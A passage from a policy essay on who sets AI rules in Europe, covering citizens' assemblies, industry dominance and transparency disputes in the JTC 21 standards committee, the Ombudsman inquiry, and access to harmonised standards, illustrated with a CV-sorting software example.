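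For the CV-sorting software, experts might report that lowering the limit from 10% to 5% would give recruiters another 20,000 unsuitable applications to read for every 5,000 qualified applicants it spared. An assembly could weigh those two figures without knowing how they were calculated. The experts would still have some hidden influence, because they choose which options and drawbacks to present. An assembly therefore needs the right to call other experts and to ask for options the first experts left out.

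Having the public set the acceptable level of risk and experts judge whether a model meets it works less well for catastrophic risks. An assembly could decide to accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but no existing test can show that a model meets that limit, and experts' estimates of the odds differ by large factors. The assembly's limit would then matter less than which expert is believed. An assembly might do better to decide what evidence a developer must produce before release, and who should bear the burden of proof when experts disagree.

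### Whether the participants represent the people affected

Each trial left out people with something at stake. Anthropic's 2023 experiment excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, after pilots without that filter had produced poor data. OpenAI's trial required English, and the 81,000 interviews reached only people who already used Claude. AI can also affect people who have never used a chatbot, for example when software rejects their job applications.

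Even a perfect random sample may not satisfy the all-affected principle. If one adult in 50 is looking for work through such software, a panel of 100 will contain about two such people. Organisers can recruit more, but then the panel no longer mirrors the population, and someone has to decide how many extra seats to give people with a larger stake.

Defenders reply that the usual alternatives are worse. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* argues that a good random sample is likely to be more representative than an election or referendum with low turnout. It also discusses the philosopher Cristina Lafont's objection that if participants change their minds during the discussion, people who were not there may disagree with the result and not feel represented by it. One answer is to put the recommendation to a wider vote, as Ireland did in 2018, when voters approved a change to the constitution's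 abortion clause that a citizens' assembly had recommended. This can work only for a few broad principles, because a referendum on every error limit would be impractical.

Landemore accepts that a global consultation run through chatbots would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because excluded groups won the vote by putting pressure on governments, often for decades, and people left out of a company's survey have no obvious way to put similar pressure on the company.

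### What stops a sponsor from ignoring the result

DemNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, points out in *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that AI companies set the agenda for their trials of public deliberation and treat the results as advice. The problem extends beyond the best-known companies. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compared 56 guidance documents with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and ten interviews. The guidance recommends participation partly to shift power towards affected communities, but the practitioners' companies mainly involved people for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers and complying with the law. The survey used a convenience sample, so it cannot give precise rates for the industry.

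A public sponsor is not necessarily more faithful to participants' recommendations. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but his government later dropped or weakened many of them. Publishing the recommendations at least lets people see when this happens, and requiring the sponsor to give reasons for each refusal would make it more embarrassing.

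A stronger remedy is for the regulator to commit to the assembly's decision before knowing what it is. The regulator could ask experts which limits on wrongful rejections are feasible and, if they answered 3% to 8%, promise to adopt whichever limit in that range the assembly chose. That would count as delegated power on Arnstein's ladder, although a legislature could still take the power back.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* outlines a more permanent body, a council of 100 representative citizens who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would not draft AI constitutions but would select three from a pool of candidates that came partly from the leading AI companies. It would have more power than the participants in any of the companies' trials, but it could not settle a hard question that every candidate constitution left to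 the developer.

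## Who takes part in setting AI standards

Members of the public have almost no direct say in AI standards at present, so a standard's claim to rest on consensus depends on who belongs to the committee that wrote it. The Guide 2 definition of consensus sets no quotas for different interests, so a committee of 50 engineers and one consumer advocate could meet it if the advocate had enough time and knowledge to sustain an objection. Even a balanced committee could fail to meet it if half the members did not read the drafts. Counting members by interest is therefore only a starting point, and the count for JTC 21 is disputed.

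### Two counts of the same committee

*Bias baked in* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2025) identified 143 people involved in JTC 21. It counted people who said on LinkedIn that they worked on the committee, people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and a few found through sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143, 78 (55%) represented companies (54) or consultancies (24), 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society. The other 29 belonged to none of these groups.

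JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent the committee's members and observers a questionnaire in March 2025. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published with the task group's help, reports that 146 of 195 eligible people answered and that these respondents may not be representative.

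Two months before the questionnaire, however, the European Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants", although the Commission had no official figures at the time.

Both counts can be accurate, because each missed people. The Commission put JTC 21's membership at more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, Corporate Europe Observatory did not find 57 of them, and companies and consultancies could have made up between 39% and 68% of the membership. The questionnaire has a similar gap, since 146 of 195 people answered. If 74 of those who answered, or just over half, came from outside industry, the share of all 195 from outside industry could be anywhere from 38% to 63%, depending on how many of the people who did not answer worked in industry. These are extreme cases, but a modest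 difference between those who answered and those who didn't would be enough to reverse the majority.

Both counts also rely on what people say about themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some members advertise their role more than others, but a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant has less to gain. The questionnaire asked people which interest they represented, and a self-employed consultant might sincerely answer "independent". Moving the consultants is enough to change the result in Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample:

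| | Companies and any consultants counted with them | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants count as business | 78 (55%) | 65 (45%) |
| Consultants count as independent | 54 (38%) | 89 (62%) |

It is hard to say which row is closer to the truth. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, but other consultants may have no such client.

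The membership may also have changed between the two counts. A JTC 21 meeting in February 2024 drew just over 100 people, and one in November 2025 had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, according to ETUC's newsletters of March 2024 and December 2025.

Neither source has an obvious reason to favor industry. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and a trade union representative leads the task group that ran the questionnaire. The most reasonable reading is that business representatives and other members are roughly equal in number. That is still far from parity between companies and the people their products affect, because "more than half" combines four groups, and civil society alone was 9% of the LinkedIn sample. *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a paper on the legitimacy of standards bodies, claims more than the data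 support when it states that over half of the committee's members represent corporate interests.

To settle the matter, researchers would need the full list of registered experts, with each one's employer and, for consultants, the clients who pay for the work. CEN and CENELEC keep affiliations confidential, and the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. Researchers would also need to know who attended each meeting, who proposed each change to a draft and which changes the group accepted. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) says the task group planned to propose indicators that working groups could use to judge their own inclusiveness. Indicators based on accepted changes would be more useful than another count of participants.

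### Who drafts, chairs and votes

In its LinkedIn sample, Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. These add up to at least 15 people, about a tenth of the sample, which is little evidence that a few technology giants hold most of the seats. The case that these companies dominate depends instead on what their employees do in the committee, and the evidence for that comes mostly from interviews.

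The first draft of a standard matters a great deal. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to that text. For the CV-sorting software, a developer could submit the 8% limit it already uses, and a trade union would have to argue for a lower one.

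Few people write AI standards. An officer on one national AI committee estimated that about 20 people keep track of the work there and that at most five write the standards. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and also served as JTC 21's editor for it. An editor chooses the wording that the other experts discuss, but cannot simply overrule them.

JTC 21 has concentrated drafting among even fewer people. In October 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked it to set up small groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which would then go to the working groups for final comments. According to ETUC's November 2025 newsletter, some experts were concerned, and the chair prepared an implementation plan to take their concerns into account. Choosing experts who are already active is efficient, but it favours those whose employers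 pay them to take part.

Large technology companies do not control the leading positions, however. Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, leads the working group on operational aspects, which writes the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. These are among the most important standards for the AI Act. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) announced that the consumer organisation ANEC had joined it as co-chair. The leader of a working group has real influence, partly by judging whether the experts agree. But small firms sell AI systems too, and small developers may dislike an expensive test for job-applicant software as much as large developers do.

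Civil society has the least power in the votes, which belong to national standards bodies. Each body forms its position in a "mirror committee", a national group that follows the European work. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three countries that publish the membership of theirs:

- In France, more than half of the members came from industry, 18% were academics or researchers and 4% came from civil society.
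- In the United Kingdom, more than half came from industry, about a fifth were academics and two of the 89 members came from civil society.
- In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members came from industry, and different branches of Philips outnumbered the civil society organisations.

These figures come from published lists, so they are better evidence than the LinkedIn count, but countries that publish their lists may differ from those that don't. They suggest that membership is less balanced in the mirror committees than in the European working groups, even though balance matters most in the mirror committees. A consumer group can argue for a stricter limit in a working group and then find that hardly anyone in the mirror committees supports it.

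A multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory of an apparent consensus in which people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions but turned out to "all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer association BEUC, also saw experts from one company support each other's comments from different countries. These are anecdotes, but the problem is serious because international standards bodies treat agreement between countries as evidence that a rule suits different places. Agreement among seven colleagues is evidence of this only if they would have disagreed when their country's interests diverged from their employer's.

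Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national committee, but can influence that position beforehand and choose how firmly to defend it.

National votes can still go against the experts. On 14 October 2025 the SBS-led working group agreed unanimously on its draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard. At public enquiry, the draft failed both the count of countries and the population-weighted count, and received 1,288 comments. According to ETUC, the draft's editor then proposed responses to the comments, and a five-day meeting in London in March 2026 was to deal with requests to reconsider them. We cannot tell from the result which interests opposed the first draft. But a working group's agreement is poor evidence that the countries that sent its members agree, so counting those members identifies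 only some of those who decide.

### What taking part costs

An earlier version of the risk management standard received more than 1,300 comments, according to ETUC's September 2025 newsletter. At three minutes each, reading and considering them all would take 65 hours. A company employee who worked on standards full time could finish in under two weeks, but a volunteer with five hours a week would need three months. By then, the working group might have settled the points the volunteer cared about.

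The workload is heavy enough that JTC 21 published a paper in March 2025 with tips for managing experts' stress. Newcomers also have to learn the procedures. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. Participants usually pay for their own travel, and companies or organisations that want to join a national delegation may have to pay a membership fee.

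EU law tries to reduce this disadvantage by funding four organisations, called Annex III organisations after the part of the standardisation regulation that sets the conditions for them. The table gives the average annual grants that the European Commission reported.

| Organisation | Interest | EU grants per year | Part in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on operational aspects |
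| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness task group and joins technical discussions |

The grants add up to about €4.2 million a year, but they cover standards on every subject, not only AI. If a full-time expert cost €100,000 a year including travel, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to follow everything from protective clothing to recruitment software. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU funding covers most of these organisations' costs of taking part. But that finding compares the grants with what the organisations spend. Small organisations spend little partly because they don't have much money, and matching the large companies would cost them much more.

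Each of these four Annex III organisations can submit a formal opinion on a draft, a right that other experts do not have (CEN and CENELEC, 2026). Every voter can see the opinion while the ballot is open. The organisation has no vote, so it can influence the result only by persuading national bodies.

It might therefore do more good to strengthen consumer groups and trade unions within each country. Of the 14 member states that answered the European Commission's survey *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024), eight had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standards work, and four had one for all of these groups. A contact person alone would not change the balance, but a trade union that does not know whom to call is unlikely to join a mirror committee.

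Other groups, including Equinet (a network of equality bodies), the children's rights organisation 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, are active in JTC 21 without this funding. The Commission says that clearly more civil society experts take part than in standards work for other product safety laws. This is probably true, but it is a low bar for the AI Act because those laws rarely raise questions about discrimination.

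### The international committee

Choices made in SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI, can shape European standards before a European trade union has seen them. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to ISO and IEC texts. In 2025 European national bodies voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, although it will not count as a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

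According to Roberts and Ziosi, SC 42 has 45 participating countries, which must vote, and 25 observing countries. So about 120 of the 193 UN members have no part in it, even as observers. Still, one of the 50 experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said the AI standards process was the most diverse they had been involved in.

Roberts and Ziosi deliberately chose interviewees with different roles, including standards writers, government and company users of standards, and members of rival organisations. The sample can't show how common an opinion is, but it is good for identifying barriers to taking part. Interviewees said the time and money needed largely keep out three groups: civil society, small and medium-sized firms, and people from the Global South (a loose term for poorer countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America). One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than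 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another contrasted well-paid experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Eighty hours is probably an exaggeration, but even 40 would be eight times as many.

Richer countries sent much larger delegations, and members from the Global South often abstained because they had taken less part in the work. Countries are formally equal, but this does little for a country that lacks the resources to form an opinion on a draft. ISO and IEC ignore abstentions when they count votes, so abstentions lower the number of votes a draft needs to pass. If only the 45 participating countries vote on a limit for wrongful rejections, and none abstain, the draft needs 34 votes in favour, because 12 votes against would exceed the permitted quarter. If 15 abstain, it needs only 23. Those 15 countries could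 have blocked the draft by voting no.

Corporate employees also held many of the leading positions in SC 42 when Corporate Europe Observatory examined it. Its chair was a vice-president of Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Of the editors named for seven international AI standards, six represented companies. ISO and IEC publish no recent breakdown of participants by interest. A 2004 study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants in ISO standards and non-governmental organisations 3%, but it is too old to be much evidence about participation in AI standards.

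Civil society organisations that have a place in JTC 21 do not automatically get one in SC 42. None of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter could attend SC 42's meeting in Sydney in October 2025, so they reported on it from documents. Dornier pointed out that following both committees would require twice the resources.

Some of the companies with the most advanced AI are missing too. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI and several similar developers were largely absent because they had no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. They can put their efforts into faster organisations instead. The usual complaint about "Big Tech" therefore covers two problems: established technology companies have a lot of influence over the standards, and some newer developers contribute little of their knowledge.

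Efforts to widen participation have begun. After a proposal from Canada, SC 42 surveyed its members in 2025 about how they recruit and keep participants. The US standards agency NIST and Britain's AI Standards Hub have run trials that invite more people to comment on drafts, though some civil society interviewees doubted that anything short of full participation would give them real influence. Broader participation can also delay agreement. Interviewees said that newcomers who could not attend regularly had reopened questions on which the group had nearly agreed.

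### Whether industry should be central

The Commission argues that industry's large role is reasonable because turning legal requirements into technical ones takes industry's expertise, and because private companies are the main users of harmonised standards. It rejected a proposal to apply the rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Such a rule would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, so JTC 21 would lose people who know how the systems behave.

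The argument from expertise has practical support. At the November 2025 meeting, Commission officials said a shortage of technical expertise was largely responsible for the delays to AI standards, so removing company engineers would make the shortage worse. Trade unions do not want to remove them either. ETUC (2025) calls it "normal" that most of the 200 or so responses to a Commission consultation on standardisation came from business associations, because standard-setting is mainly by and for business. It asks that others be able to take part when the subject requires it.

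Expertise justifies including engineers on the committee, but it does not by itself justify giving them a majority. An engineer from one developer can explain why a test on a reference set of job applications is unreliable. Six more from the same company add little knowledge, though they may make the view look more widely shared. The committee also needs expertise that developers often lack, such as knowledge of discrimination law or of how employers treat older applicants.

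A committee drawn mainly from one side can miss a basic problem. An expert who took part in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged ISO's definition of risk until JTC 21 considered it in the context of the AI Act. The definition could let companies balance harm to people's rights against profit. The account is one person's recollection, but the Commission later rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of the same definition.

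The argument that companies use the standards is weaker. Companies have to follow the rules and pay for the tests, which gives them a strong claim to be heard on cost and feasibility. But people who rely on the standards for protection also use them. A job applicant may lose an interview because of an accuracy standard they never read. Most safety rules restrict some people to protect others, and calling companies the main users leaves out the people protected.

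In a 2025 doctoral thesis on AI standards, Gornet concludes that large multinationals are over-represented in European standards bodies and have significant influence there. The Commission's objection to conflict-of-interest rules does not apply to milder remedies. For example, JTC 21 could limit each company to two experts across all national delegations. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, this would remove two people each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, but all three companies could still contribute their knowledge. The limit would have to cover consultants paid by a company, or companies could easily evade it.

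Even with such a limit, the value of agreement in the committee would depend on the subject. For a standard on keeping logs, the present membership is probably broad enough, since engineers know most of what matters and ANEC and ETUC can object if a format makes complaints harder to investigate. It is less adequate for deciding how many qualified applicants an employer may wrongly reject. The organisations closest to representing those applicants can comment on the draft but not vote on it, and they may have two seats out of 89 in the mirror committees that instruct the voters.

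## How much of the process must be public

CEN and CENELEC do not publish each expert's employer, so it is hard to settle how many members of JTC 21 work for industry. Outsiders also cannot read most of the committee's papers.

Suppose the finished standard on CV-sorting software requires developers to set "an appropriate limit" on wrongful rejections. A trade union that had asked for a 5% limit would need three different documents to find out whether the committee considered that figure, who opposed it and what happened to the union's comment.

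| | What the union could check | Who can read it now |
|---|---|---|
| Final standard | Whether the text sets a limit | Buyers, and anyone who asks the Commission once it has cited the standard |
| Drafts | Whether an earlier version contained the 5%, and when it disappeared | Members of the committee; the public usually sees one draft, at the public enquiry |
| Participants' affiliations | Whether the experts who opposed the 5% worked for developers | Nobody; members can look up only which national body appointed each expert |
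| Minutes | Whether anyone kept up an objection, and how the chair dealt with it | Members of the committee |
| Reasons for rejecting comments | Whether the committee answered the union's evidence | Probably only the bodies taking part, since their working documents are internal |

The final standard is enough for a developer that wants to comply or a critic who thinks the rule is too weak. Anyone who wants to know whether the committee reached consensus also needs other documents, usually several. For example, minutes might record that experts from seven countries opposed the 5%, but without their affiliations the union could not tell that all seven had the same employer.

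### Access to finished standards

Standards bodies own the copyright in their standards and sell copies, so for a long time people had to pay to read rules that EU law relied on. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this by asking the Commission for four harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toys and chemicals (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

The public has a right to see documents that EU institutions hold. But an institution must refuse a request if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission refused the two organisations' request because of the copyright and saw no overriding public interest. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal, and the organisations appealed.

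On 5 March 2024, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Public.Resource.Org* for the parties seeking access to the standards. According to IPPT's *CJEU, 5 March 2024* (2024), the Court held, as it had in *James Elliott*, that the standards "form part of EU law owing to their legal effects". It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, based on the rule of law and the principles of transparency, openness and good governance, and annulled the Commission's refusal.

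The judgment gives people a right to ask the Commission for a copy, but standards bodies can still sell their standards. Standards Norway's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* stresses that the Court did not question the copyright itself. But Ducato (2023) reports that Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court, thought EU law should be freely accessible to anyone, and seriously doubted whether copyright would protect the four standards even if the Court classified them differently.

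If free access means that standards bodies sell fewer copies, they will have to find the money elsewhere, and raising membership fees would make it even harder for a small consumer group to join a national committee. Public funding would avoid this problem, and it seems fair for the public to help pay for texts that work as law.

Public access to standards matters more for AI than it did for toys. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* notes that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to attest compliance with fundamental rights. A parent can often see that a toy has broken, but a rejected job applicant cannot see whether the software made a mistake, so the written standard is one of the few things the applicant can check. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards once it has cited them. This should now include EN 18286, the quality management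 standard.

The case concerned finished standards. The Court did not decide whether the public interest also extends to drafts, agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

### What CEN and CENELEC keep confidential

Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, the bodies that cooperate in the work should not share working documents with anyone else. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the right to exploit their contributions, for the benefit of the national members that sell the standards. A developer that submits its internal testing policy as a first draft can keep using the policy, as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common text.

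The rule on naming people is in a code of conduct that the chair presents at the start of every meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as a commitment to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". The full sentence, which the European Commission gives in its reply to the Ombudsman, is narrower. It applies when someone uses meeting information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with the other person's consent. The rule is close to the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it.

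One source at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the confidentiality rules were so broad that "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee". If the rules are applied that way, they keep much more secret than their wording requires. Even people in the room may not know whom an expert represents, because speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, and consultants do not have to declare publicly who pays them.

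The committee has published more about its work than is usual. In autumn 2024 its chair, Hallensleben, released a "dashboard" of several dozen work items and called it "highly unusual" for a committee to share such information. JTC 21 also has a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described these efforts to the Ombudsman. The newsletter also covers meetings. In November 2025 ETUC promised that the next issue would report on the discussions and outcomes of the committee's Copenhagen meeting. These summaries are useful, but insiders write them and decide what to leave out.

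In January 2025 the European Commission pointed out that anyone who wants the minutes or the list of members can register with a national standards body and ask to take part. This takes time and money, and a journalist who joined could read the minutes but not publish them, so the process would be no more public than before.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. The office can recommend changes but not order them, and it has no authority over private bodies such as CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore directed its complaint at the Commission.

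In May 2025 the group had asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one of its working groups. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, before it had an answer. The complaint asked the Commission to do four things:

- publish the affiliations of the experts who develop harmonised standards;
- ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
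- make the minutes and working documents of committees and working groups public;
- improve the balance of interests in standard-setting.

On 28 August the Commission answered the request for documents. It said the responsible department did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory did not ask for a formal review of this answer, which it would have needed to do before going to court.

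The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September with a letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The Commission had earlier denied responsibility for how the standards bodies work, which she found hard to reconcile with the case law. She put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members with their affiliations.

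In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process but defended the confidentiality of drafts and minutes.

Anjinho wrote again on 30 April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman welcomed the reply's detail on monitoring and inclusiveness but thought important questions about transparency remained, and asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from standards bodies and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting process.

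According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it meaningfully reviewed their standards before approving them, and it was working to increase the participation of civil society. But Anjinho stressed the importance of transparency in designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use its means to make standards bodies more open, and suggested ways to do so. The European Ombudsman announced the result two days later under a headline about the request for more transparency rather than the finding of no maladministration.

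Both sides can find support in this outcome. The Commission did not break the rules of good administration, but the Ombudsman had no authority to decide whether CEN and CENELEC are open enough. Anjinho probably would not have made the suggestions if the present level of openness were satisfactory.

### Whether drafts deserve the same access

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission relies on the Court's reasoning in *Public.Resource.Org*. A harmonised standard is part of EU law because of its legal effects, which begin only when the Commission cites it. Drafts, agendas, minutes and experts' contributions have no such effects, so the Commission concludes that the judgment creates no overriding public interest in disclosing them.

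Corporate Europe Observatory argued in its complaint that the principles of openness and transparency should apply to how harmonised standards are developed as well as to the finished text. It also claimed an overriding public interest in knowing the affiliations of people who draft rules that will affect fundamental rights.

The Commission has the better reading of the judgment, since people need the final text to know what the rule is, and nobody can violate a draft. But people also need to see drafts while there is still time to change them. Parliaments publish bills for this reason, although a bill has no legal effect either. In *De Capitani* (2018), the EU's General Court annulled the European Parliament's refusal to release compromise texts from closed negotiations on new laws, because the chance to comment on laws in the making is part of citizens' democratic rights. *De Capitani*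 does not settle the matter for standards committees, which are not legislatures, but it shows that the public can have a strong interest in seeing a text that has no legal effect.

The Commission can reply that the public enquiry already meets this need because anyone can comment on the draft. This is a good answer on the wording of a standard but a weaker one on how the committee arrived at it. If the draft called for an "appropriate" limit, the trade union would not know that the experts had dropped a 5% limit a month earlier, or what evidence had persuaded them.

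A request for documents is also too slow to help. Corporate Europe Observatory waited about 15 weeks for an answer, although EU law normally allows 15 working days. A public enquiry lasts 12 weeks, so a union that asked for the background papers on the first day and also waited 15 weeks would receive them about three weeks after the enquiry closed.

### Commercial interests and documents the Commission does not hold

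The Commission also argues that the law requires it to withhold preparatory material because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. This argument is most convincing for a late draft, since a company might use a nearly final text instead of buying the standard, particularly if the committee made few changes after the enquiry.

But once the Commission cites a standard, anyone can ask it for the final text, so releasing the old drafts too should reduce the standards bodies' sales very little. Minutes are an even poorer substitute for a standard, unless they reproduce long passages of it, and a list of employers is no substitute at all. The Commission says only that the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model of disclosing who belongs to a group, or what the group produces, "would have to be assessed". That is a reason to assess it, which should not take long for a list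 of employers.

The Commission's claim that it did not hold the documents is more of an obstacle, because the public's right of access covers only documents that an institution has. The Commission replied that the responsible department held nothing about JTC 21's membership or ongoing work when Corporate Europe Observatory made its request in May 2025. Yet officials had reviewed all the draft standards that February. When the Commission replied, seven officials were registered with the committee as observers, and five in the AI Office could open its folders on the online platform. The Commission may be right that reading a file on someone else's platform is not the same as holding it, but this would be a poor basis for deciding what must be public, because the Commission could supervise a process closely and have nothing to disclose as long as it left the documents on the platform.

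The Commission objects that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude industry. This does not answer most of the complaint, because none of Corporate Europe Observatory's four demands would bar anyone from the committee. An engineer paid by a developer could disclose that conflict of interest publicly and stay on the committee.

### Candour and compromise

A better argument for confidentiality, which the Commission's reply does not make, is that people negotiate more honestly in private. An engineer might admit in a closed meeting that their employer's software wrongly rejects 9% of qualified applicants and would need two years to meet a 5% limit. The engineer would probably not say so if a newspaper could print it. A trade union representative might accept a 6% limit in return for a better test but could not suggest it in public without angering the union's members.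 Experts are also supposed to act in a personal capacity, which is harder if their employers can read in the minutes that they conceded a point.

One precedent is the convention that met behind closed doors in 1787 to write the US Constitution. James Madison, a delegate, reportedly said later that the convention would never have agreed on a constitution in public.

The argument for secrecy is weaker when the aim is to protect company information than when it is to allow compromise. A large JTC 21 meeting can have about 200 registered participants, including the engineer's competitors and Commission officials. An engineer who reveals the 9% there has already told many of the people who could use it against the company. Secrecy helps the union representative more, because the representative mainly needs protection from people outside the room.

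But secrecy also protects an expert with a bad argument. A developer's representative who wants an 8% limit because a lower one would cost too much may claim in private that nothing lower is technically possible. If the claim appeared in public minutes, researchers outside the committee could test it. But if meetings are public, members may settle the limit privately beforehand and read out prepared statements at the meeting, and the public record would then leave out the discussion that decided the limit.

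It is hard to say which effect is stronger in a standards committee, and it probably depends on the subject. It is valuable for experts to be candid about what a test can measure, and they can usually do so without revealing anything personal. When the committee decides how many qualified people an employer may turn away, those people have a stronger claim to know who argued for which figure. In either case, the argument from candour supports keeping remarks private during negotiations, but not hiding who took part. The delegates in 1787 debated in secret, but their names and states were public, and newspapers printed the constitution before the states voted on it.

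### Disclosure without attributed remarks

CEN and CENELEC could therefore publish affiliations without revealing who said what. A register could show, for instance, that one developer had four experts in three national delegations. The register would settle most of the dispute over the committee's membership and help outsiders judge whether national delegations agreed because their experts worked for the same company.

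The Commission has cited data protection as a reason to keep the list of members private. CEN and CENELEC could ask experts to consent to publication when they register, or publish the number of experts from each employer without names. Consultants would have to declare the clients who pay for their standards work, but not their other clients. A register that listed only their consultancies would not show who was paying for that work.

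The code of conduct would not prevent this, because it concerns information from meetings. The greater practical difficulty is that the platform does not record employers, so somebody would have to collect them. The inclusiveness task group's 2025 questionnaire suggests that this is feasible. However, its full results are on the same closed platform, so the public cannot check the Commission's summary.

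Minutes need more care, but a committee could publish them with objections attributed to a type of participant, such as "a consumer organisation", instead of a named person. This would work better in large groups, because readers could easily identify the only consumer organisation in a small one. The committee could also release fuller minutes after the Commission cites the standard, when the negotiations are over but researchers can still find out why the 5% limit disappeared. The delay would keep most of the benefit of candour, although experts who expect to negotiate with each other again might still speak less freely.

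Publishing the reasons for rejecting comments should be easier. CEN and CENELEC committees already have to decide how to handle each comment from the public enquiry, so publishing their answers would add little work. Commenters could mark trade secrets for removal. An answer such as "rejected: the reference set already includes older applicants" does not reveal who proposed it, but the trade union could check whether it was true. Of these measures, this one would probably help people outside the committee most, because they could correct a factual mistake before the final vote if the answers came out in time.

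The Commission has some ways to encourage such changes. Its request for AI standards already obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part. In a future request, the Commission could also ask them to publish a register of affiliations and their answers to comments. The two organisations could refuse such a request, but if no standards body accepted it, the Commission could write common specifications itself. A change in the law would give openness a firmer basis than a condition in each request. ANEC and BEUC want the EU's standardisation regulation to reflect the special status of harmonised standards as part of EU law, and the reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 gives legislators a chance to do this.

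## Whether agreement can be reached in time

Answering comments in public and bringing in more consumer groups would both take time, and JTC 21 was already late. A fair process does job applicants little good if it finishes years after employers have bought CV-sorting software. The EU used two methods to fill in the details of the AI Act. Standards bodies are writing consensus standards for high-risk systems, which include CV-sorting software. For general-purpose models, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice after a wide consultation. The experts finished in a little over nine months, while the first standard took more than three years and the others are still unfinished.

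### Why the standards were late

The Commission made its request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The committee's managers knew this was ambitious. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's February 2024 presentation, *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request*, included a slide on how to build solid standards in two years "instead of 3-5 years". Another slide listed the talents the committee needed, including "People who can write (!)" and "People who can build consensus (!!)".

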